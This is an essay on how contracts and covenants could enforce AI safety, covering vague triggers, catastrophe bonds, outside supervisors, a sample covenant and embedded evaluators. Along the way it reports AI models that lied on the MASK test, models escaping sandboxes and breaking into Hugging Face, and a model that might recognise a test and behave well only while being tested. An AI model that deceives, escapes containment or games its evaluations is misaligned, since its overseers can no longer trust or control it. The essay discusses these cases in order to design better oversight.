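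An investor might agree to pay 80% of the cost of extra safety work if a model creates a biological risk, and 20% if it creates a cyber risk. If the model then begins to deceive its testers, neither clause covers the $100 million of work needed. The developer would argue from the biological clause that the investor should pay $80 million, and the investor would argue from the cyber clause that it should pay $20 million. If they split the bill equally, each would feel cheated of $30 million. If each retaliated by cooperating less, and this cost the other $15 million, they would lose $30 million between them. Without the two clauses, they might have thought an equal split fair from the start. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find that, in their main model, leaving a contingency out of the contract is always better when the parties agree on what a reasonable division is.

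The AGI clause did complicate other negotiations, since Microsoft used its veto over OpenAI's restructuring to weaken the clause. But that could have been ordinary bargaining over money, without any sense of grievance. The theory that extra contingencies breed resentment also has trouble explaining why AI companies and their investors agree to contingencies about revenue and computing capacity.

### An advantage for whoever decides

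Drafters may also leave a term vague because vagueness suits one of the parties. In *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, Thomas (2023) first asks drafters whether a vague term would give their own side a material strategic advantage, and advises them to use it if so. Questions about errors and transaction costs come later. Hill describes a party that would lose an argument about a clause in negotiations, and so prefers to leave the point open and argue it in court if necessary.

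Loose wording usually helps the party that gets to apply it first. That party should therefore resist precision, while the other side should ask for it. The known safety terms mostly follow this pattern:

- OpenAI's board applied the loose definition of AGI in 2019, and the later changes protected Microsoft.
- The Department of War, whose lawyers are the first to judge what is "lawful", insisted on that word, while Anthropic wanted named prohibitions.
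- Musk announced a right to act on "harm" to humanity that his own company would presumably interpret.
- Developers judge their own compliance with frameworks that consist mostly of standards.

Outsiders often establish the facts behind commercial triggers, so neither party can expect to gain much from a loose definition. This is a better explanation than the cost of drafting for why safety terms are vaguer than commercial ones.

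The parties may have named someone to decide whether an event had occurred because they couldn't define the event, rather than because anyone sought the advantage of a vague term. Control can substitute in this way for contingencies that a contract can't specify. Both explanations could easily have been true in 2019, when OpenAI had no good test for AGI to offer and its board gained from the lack of one.

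### Stated reasons and inferred ones

The people involved have mostly spoken publicly about terms they changed or dropped. Microsoft's wish for "certainty" and Altman's remark that AGI was now close help explain why OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause, and support the idea that a vague term causes more problems as the event it describes gets nearer. Neither explains why the companies originally accepted such a loose definition.

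In its Charter, OpenAI promised to assist a rival but openly left the details to later agreements, postponing the drafting much as Scott and Triantis describe.

Karnofsky complained that Anthropic's pause pledge put pressure on the company's assessments of its models. His complaint is the best-documented argument for loosening a safety trigger, and it implies that a strict consequence can corrupt the measurement that triggers it. But the Charter and the pledge are both policies, so neither shows why anyone left a contract vague.

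Other motives are inferred from who benefited, but a company can benefit from a term that it accepted in haste or because nobody in the negotiations had a better one. Still, it is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI valued a loose definition as leverage, and that investors left out safety triggers because a trigger might later stop a profitable release.

### The defence of vague terms

Exact terms go out of date. Many takeover lawyers added terrorism to their clauses after 2001, and in 2007 a group of lawyers suggested adding a credit crunch, measured by the gap between two interest rates. Neither addition would have helped with the 2020 pandemic, which Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart say few contracts had anticipated. A 2019 safety clause that named the best tests of the day would be just as useless for 2026 models.

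With an exact term, the other side also knows how far it can go without breaching the contract. A developer that must stay below a score on a named test can train the model to score low on that test, or release a model that scores just one point under the limit. Thomas advises drafters to choose a vague term if a precise one would contain serious errors or be easy to circumvent, and sometimes to add precise illustrations. A clause might cover "any serious safety incident, including an intrusion into another company's computers". The example makes clear that such intrusions count, and the general words still cover incidents that nobody has thought of.

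Detailed contracts can make people less cooperative, too. Epstein (2014), in *Facilitating Incomplete Contracts*, reviews research in which close control signalled mistrust and led people to do only what the contract required. She thinks looser terms are most useful where the parties are inventing something together, as in many AI partnerships, but concedes the evidence is not settled. An investor might not want to rely on goodwill when its partner would lose billions of dollars by being careful.

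Choi and Triantis argue that the expense of litigation can be useful. Suppose an investor withholds $200 million after accusing a developer of a serious safety failure, and the developer knows whether the accusation is true. A lawsuit would cost the developer $60 million, and it would win 80% of the time if it were innocent but 20% of the time if it were guilty. An innocent developer would sue because it expects to recover $160 million, while a guilty one would expect only $40 million and accept the loss. This discourages the investor from making false accusations and a guilty developer from contesting true ones. An inexpensive numerical test would not separate innocent developers from guilty ones in this way, and it would sometimes give the wrong answer with nobody able to contest it.

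The filter stops working when too much money is at stake. If a $5 billion instalment were in dispute, even the guilty developer would expect to win $1 billion, so it would be willing to spend $60 million on the attempt. Most AI financings are at least this large. The parties could restore the filter by limiting what the developer can recover, for example to a fixed fee, as many takeover agreements do.

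Uncertainty might also make a cautious developer behave better. In the model that Dütting and colleagues build on, one party offers several possible payment rules, and the other judges each possible action by the rule that would pay least for it. The first party can then get the same effort for less money. By analogy, a developer that feared the strictest reading of "appropriate safeguards" might do more than a precise clause would require. But a company with experienced lawyers may expect the most lenient reading and be prepared to argue for it.

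These benefits depend on courts enforcing a loose term. Epstein warns that judges may refuse to enforce a contract that is too indefinite, or may interpret ambiguous words against whoever drafted them. In takeovers, buyers who rely on a generally worded material adverse change clause usually lose. When Hexion tried to abandon its $10.6 billion purchase of Huntsman, the two companies couldn't agree on which measure of earnings to use or which periods to compare, and the court found no material adverse change. In one of the few cases where a court did find such a change, the contract had set a threshold of $50,000.

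An investor that blocked a release under a vague safety clause would have to pay damages if a court disagreed that the clause applied, so it might well let the release go ahead.

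## Proposals for more precise safety covenants

An exact clause would specify when an investor may block a release, but nobody can yet write the right test for the models of 2030. Most proposals therefore fix only part of the term in advance, such as who will decide, or replace danger with a proxy that is easier to measure.

### Tools for an unpredictable future

In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe looks for ways to write agreements that will still make sense after advanced AI has changed the world. Since drafters can't provide for events they don't know are possible, he suggests that the parties agree now to be bound by certain decisions they or others make later, within set limits.

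One of his tools is the *option*, an offer that one party can't withdraw and the other may accept later. An option could make a safety pause affordable. Suppose a developer must buy $10 billion of computing power a year, and the supplier lets it postpone six months of purchases for $300 million. A developer worried about a model could stop training for $300 million instead of paying $5 billion for computing power it isn't using. The contract doesn't have to define danger, because the developer alone decides whether to pause.

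The law also excuses parties when circumstances change drastically. O'Keefe gives the example of a business that rented neon signs before wartime rules restricted lighting at night. These doctrines would rarely help a developer that pauses by choice, since nothing prevents it from using the chips.

The parties can also agree to renegotiate after a stated event, but they need to settle in advance what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms continue, whoever prefers them can stall. If the developer can't release its model until both sides agree, the investor can demand cheaper shares as well as better safeguards.

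O'Keefe's other tools are standards and outside decision-makers. Drafters already know the advantages and drawbacks of standards well. Among outside decision-makers, an expert can answer a single technical question, such as whether a model passed a test. An arbitrator hears a whole dispute, like a private judge. A dispute board follows a project from the start, as engineers do on large construction sites. A board would suit a release planned for next month, because its members would already know the system.

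O'Keefe shares Epstein's worry about agreements that are too indefinite to enforce. A court might refuse to enforce "The panel shall do what is best for humanity", but would probably enforce "The panel shall decide whether the model passes the test in Schedule 1, and may update the test once a year".

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 O'Keefe and five co-authors proposed the Windfall Clause, under which a developer promises, before it is rich, to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The trigger is the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their illustration, the company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

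If world output is $120 trillion, a developer that earns $600 billion owes $4.8 billion. One that earns $2.4 trillion owes about $251 billion, nearly all of it from the 20% band.

The clause uses actual profits and published figures for world output, which are a better measure than the potential profits in OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft. A company could still evade the clause by moving profits to an affiliate, so it would have to cover the whole corporate group. The clause also doesn't measure danger, so a developer that caused a disaster before it became very profitable would owe nothing. No frontier developer is known to have signed such a clause.

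### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds, because insurers lack the records to price an AI disaster and may lack the capital to pay for one. Investors might put $100 million into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the damage, and the investors would lose that amount.

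Investors would want high interest because nobody knows the odds of a loss. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount as compensation for the uncertainty. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14%, or $10 million to $14 million a year on a $100 million bond. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

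On its own, a bond makes a developer less careful, because investors bear part of the loss. Reti and Weil would counter this with an independent index of each developer's safety practices, which would raise or lower the interest the developer pays. But even across the full range of rates they give, the safest developer would pay only $4 million a year less than the riskiest on a $100 million bond. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made cover compulsory. The savings would then matter more, though still not much to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

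Reti and Weil compare several triggers. A court's award of damages is accurate but slow. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set amount, would pay out quickly but might miss a real disaster or pay out for a harmless incident. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two, so that the money moves to a neutral account when the measurable event occurs and is released when a court finds liability.

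Investors may still avoid the bonds because an AI disaster would probably hit technology shares at the same time, whereas hurricanes rarely move the stock market. Reti and Weil answer that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, and that unsold bonds would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. Unsold bonds might also mean that investors couldn't judge the trigger.

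### A supervisor with power to stop work

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people outside the company the power to prevent harm, whereas catastrophe bonds pay out after it occurs. An independent team would work inside each laboratory with the same access as employees. The team could halt any action on a short published list. The list would cover starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. All the participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that none pays its own supervisors. The person with the power to halt these actions would not report to the chief executive.

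For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only that laboratories publish who can stop which activities. They propose a contract as the next step, followed by a law. They expect that a laboratory facing an expensive stop might withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. To make this harder, they want funders, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of money, insurance and computing power. They concede that this would bind only willing companies.

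A developer that rents from two cloud providers could move its work if only one imposed the condition. If both providers agreed to refuse service to unsupervised developers, competition authorities might treat the refusal as a boycott. Each provider could adopt the condition separately with much less legal risk, but the first to do so might lose the customer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. That would meet Kaplan's objection to acting alone, but an agreement among rivals to limit training would raise the antitrust question again.

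They also give examples of how supervisors fail. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and the auditor signed its false accounts. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The common fund addresses the first problem but not the second, since a well-paid and independent supervisor may still hesitate to halt a training run worth billions. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have the supervisor record its decisions *not* to act, for others to review, and require a waiting period before its staff could join the laboratory. They admit that it would still depend on the laboratory for access and expertise. (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, which they disclose.)

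### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A supervisor would still need thresholds, and xAI's experience shows that a numerical threshold can leave a lot undefined. In August 2025 xAI promised in its safety framework not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Testers ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to say something else. They count the second answer as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

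One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that carry out tasks on their own. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it makes sense as a score just under the limit only if it is the rate of dishonesty.)

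The figure of 71.9 was clearly above the rule's limit of 50. The dispute was over which models the rule covered, and xAI alone decided that. A computing threshold like California's could make coverage clear, although it might exclude a small but dangerous model.

A score of 49% can also be the result of luck. A model whose true rate of lying is 51% will score 49% or less on a 1,000-question test about one time in ten. If its developer can run the test five times with fresh questions and report only the best result, the reported score will be that low about four times in ten. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but a covenant should fix the number of runs and require the developer to report them all.

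Looser promises worked no better. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When Gallagher's organisation asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said the existing ones applied, then that it had done more. The same month, OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking but did not apply all the safeguards its framework seemed to require. It argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that some of the safeguards applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

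xAI had a number and the other two had standards, but each company interpreted its own promise in its own favour. An outside decider would probably have made more difference than a better definition.

### A sample covenant

The following hypothetical clause for a $2 billion loan has all six parts of a trigger. The Trustee is an independent body that acts for people outside the contract.

> 1. *Event.* A Safety Event occurs if a Covered Model can leave a closed test environment without permission. A Covered Model is any model that the Developer or an affiliate trains with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever its purpose.
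> 2. *Measure.* Before each release, the Assessor shall run the test in Schedule 1 two hundred times and report every run. The model fails if it reaches the decoy computer in any run. The Assessor may update the test once a year.
> 3. *Decider.* The Trustee shall choose the Assessor and pay it from money that the Developer deposits at signing. The Assessor's finding binds the parties unless it contains an obvious error.
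> 4. *Consequence.* If the model fails, the Developer shall not release it, and the interest rate rises by 0.25 percentage points.
> 5. *Expiry.* Both consequences end when the model passes a new round of tests. This term stays in force until 31 December 2030, even if the Developer repays the loan earlier.
> 6. *Enforcement.* The Lender or the Trustee may ask a court to enforce this term. No waiver or amendment takes effect without the Trustee's written consent.

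The words "whatever its purpose" rule out xAI's argument about coding models. The fixed end date stops the developer from escaping the covenant by repaying early, and the annual update keeps the test current.

The term still has gaps. Two hundred runs would have about an 87% chance of detecting a model that escapes once in a hundred attempts, but only about an 18% chance of detecting one that escapes once in a thousand. A model might also recognise the test and behave well during it. Because the term requires the test only before release, it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. A stricter version would require the test before the developer gave the model any demanding internal work.

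### A consequence large enough to matter

Banks already make *sustainability-linked loans*, in which the interest rate changes slightly depending on whether the borrower meets an environmental target. A safety-linked loan would work the same way. However, a rise of 0.25 percentage points on a $2 billion loan would add $5 million a year in interest, which a developer with revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter takes in roughly every 40 minutes.

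Suppose releasing a model a month earlier is worth $1 billion to this developer. The figures below are rough and are based on the assumption that the developer can borrow elsewhere.

| Consequence | Cost to the developer | Cost to whoever imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rises by 0.25 points on $2 billion | $5 million a year | None, since the lender earns more |
| Lender demands the $2 billion back, and a new loan costs one point more | $20 million a year | A good customer |
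| Investor withholds $5 billion for three months, and the developer borrows it at 9% | About $112 million | Some value of the investor's own stake |
| Trustee holds back the release for a month | $1 billion | Almost nothing |
| Supplier takes back chips rented for $1.25 billion a month | Possibly billions, with disruption for existing customers | Up to $1.25 billion a month in rent |

The three financial consequences are too small, even when the sums look large, because the developer can replace the money. A lender can't simply charge far more, because American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties out of proportion to the lender's loss. Taking back the chips would hurt the developer, but the supplier might not do it unless another customer was waiting for them.

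Holding back the release is the best of these. The more a developer is tempted to release, the more it loses by waiting, and a trustee with no stake in the company loses nothing by insisting on the hold. A lender would probably waive the hold for a fee, so the sample covenant requires the Trustee's consent. The Trustee could face the kind of pressure that reversed Altman's dismissal, so the contract should also require the Trustee to publish its reasons for any waiver.

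The difficulty is getting a developer to sign. A 5% chance each year of a one-month hold costs the developer an average of $50 million a year. To offset that, the lender would have to cut the interest rate on a $2 billion loan by 2.5 percentage points. Few lenders would, so the developer would borrow from someone else. An investor offering $35 billion, or a supplier of scarce chips, has much more bargaining power but also gains more from a quick release.

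### The testing contract between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the weaknesses they found. Early in 2026 they and their lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement to do it again, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (21 September). A summary of that report by the Korean broadcaster SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, says each company would have tested the other's commercially available models through the ordinary API, and neither would have kept the other's data.

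A person with knowledge of the talks said it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had completed their cross-testing deal before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the talks as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the companies abandoned the deal, but it relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. Nobody has published a signed contract.

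The reported terms contain no trigger that would take effect if Anthropic found a serious danger in an OpenAI model. They also cover only models already on sale, so they would not have covered the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face.

Ehsan explains why lawyers might advise against signing. A tester could use the answers from a rival's model to train a cheaper copy of it. A written warning from a rival would also be powerful evidence against a company that released the model anyway and caused harm. Musk, who has proposed similar tests between competitors, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". This liability would make the tests useful for safety, but it also gives each company a reason to avoid them.

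Amodei has worried that cooperation between leading developers might break antitrust law. On 12 September he called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of AI development, and Altman and Musk expressed support. Eight days later, paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action over the proposal. Testing a rival's models should be easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, because it doesn't limit what either company sells. Ehsan still sees a risk that two dominant companies would certify each other and make it harder for smaller ones to compete.

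### Embedded evaluators

Amodei also promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since signed contracts that fulfill part of that promise. Anthropic has given outsiders access to its systems on terms it has described but not published.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, adds that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Evaluators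 in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work is narrow and in some cases brief. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

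*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of Apollo's terms, including one trigger. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The trigger is well drafted because it is easy to prove that OpenAI declined, and Apollo can respond without going to court.

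Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

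OpenAI's lawyers have a reason to keep evaluators' access narrow, because an evaluator's report could become evidence in a lawsuit. In November California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Neither company has published a term that allows an evaluator to stop a training run or a release. An investor could still make its next instalment depend on a published METR report, as it could with the audits that Illinois will require. But the companies choose their evaluators and can let the arrangements lapse. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and OpenAI has not publicly promised to renew it.
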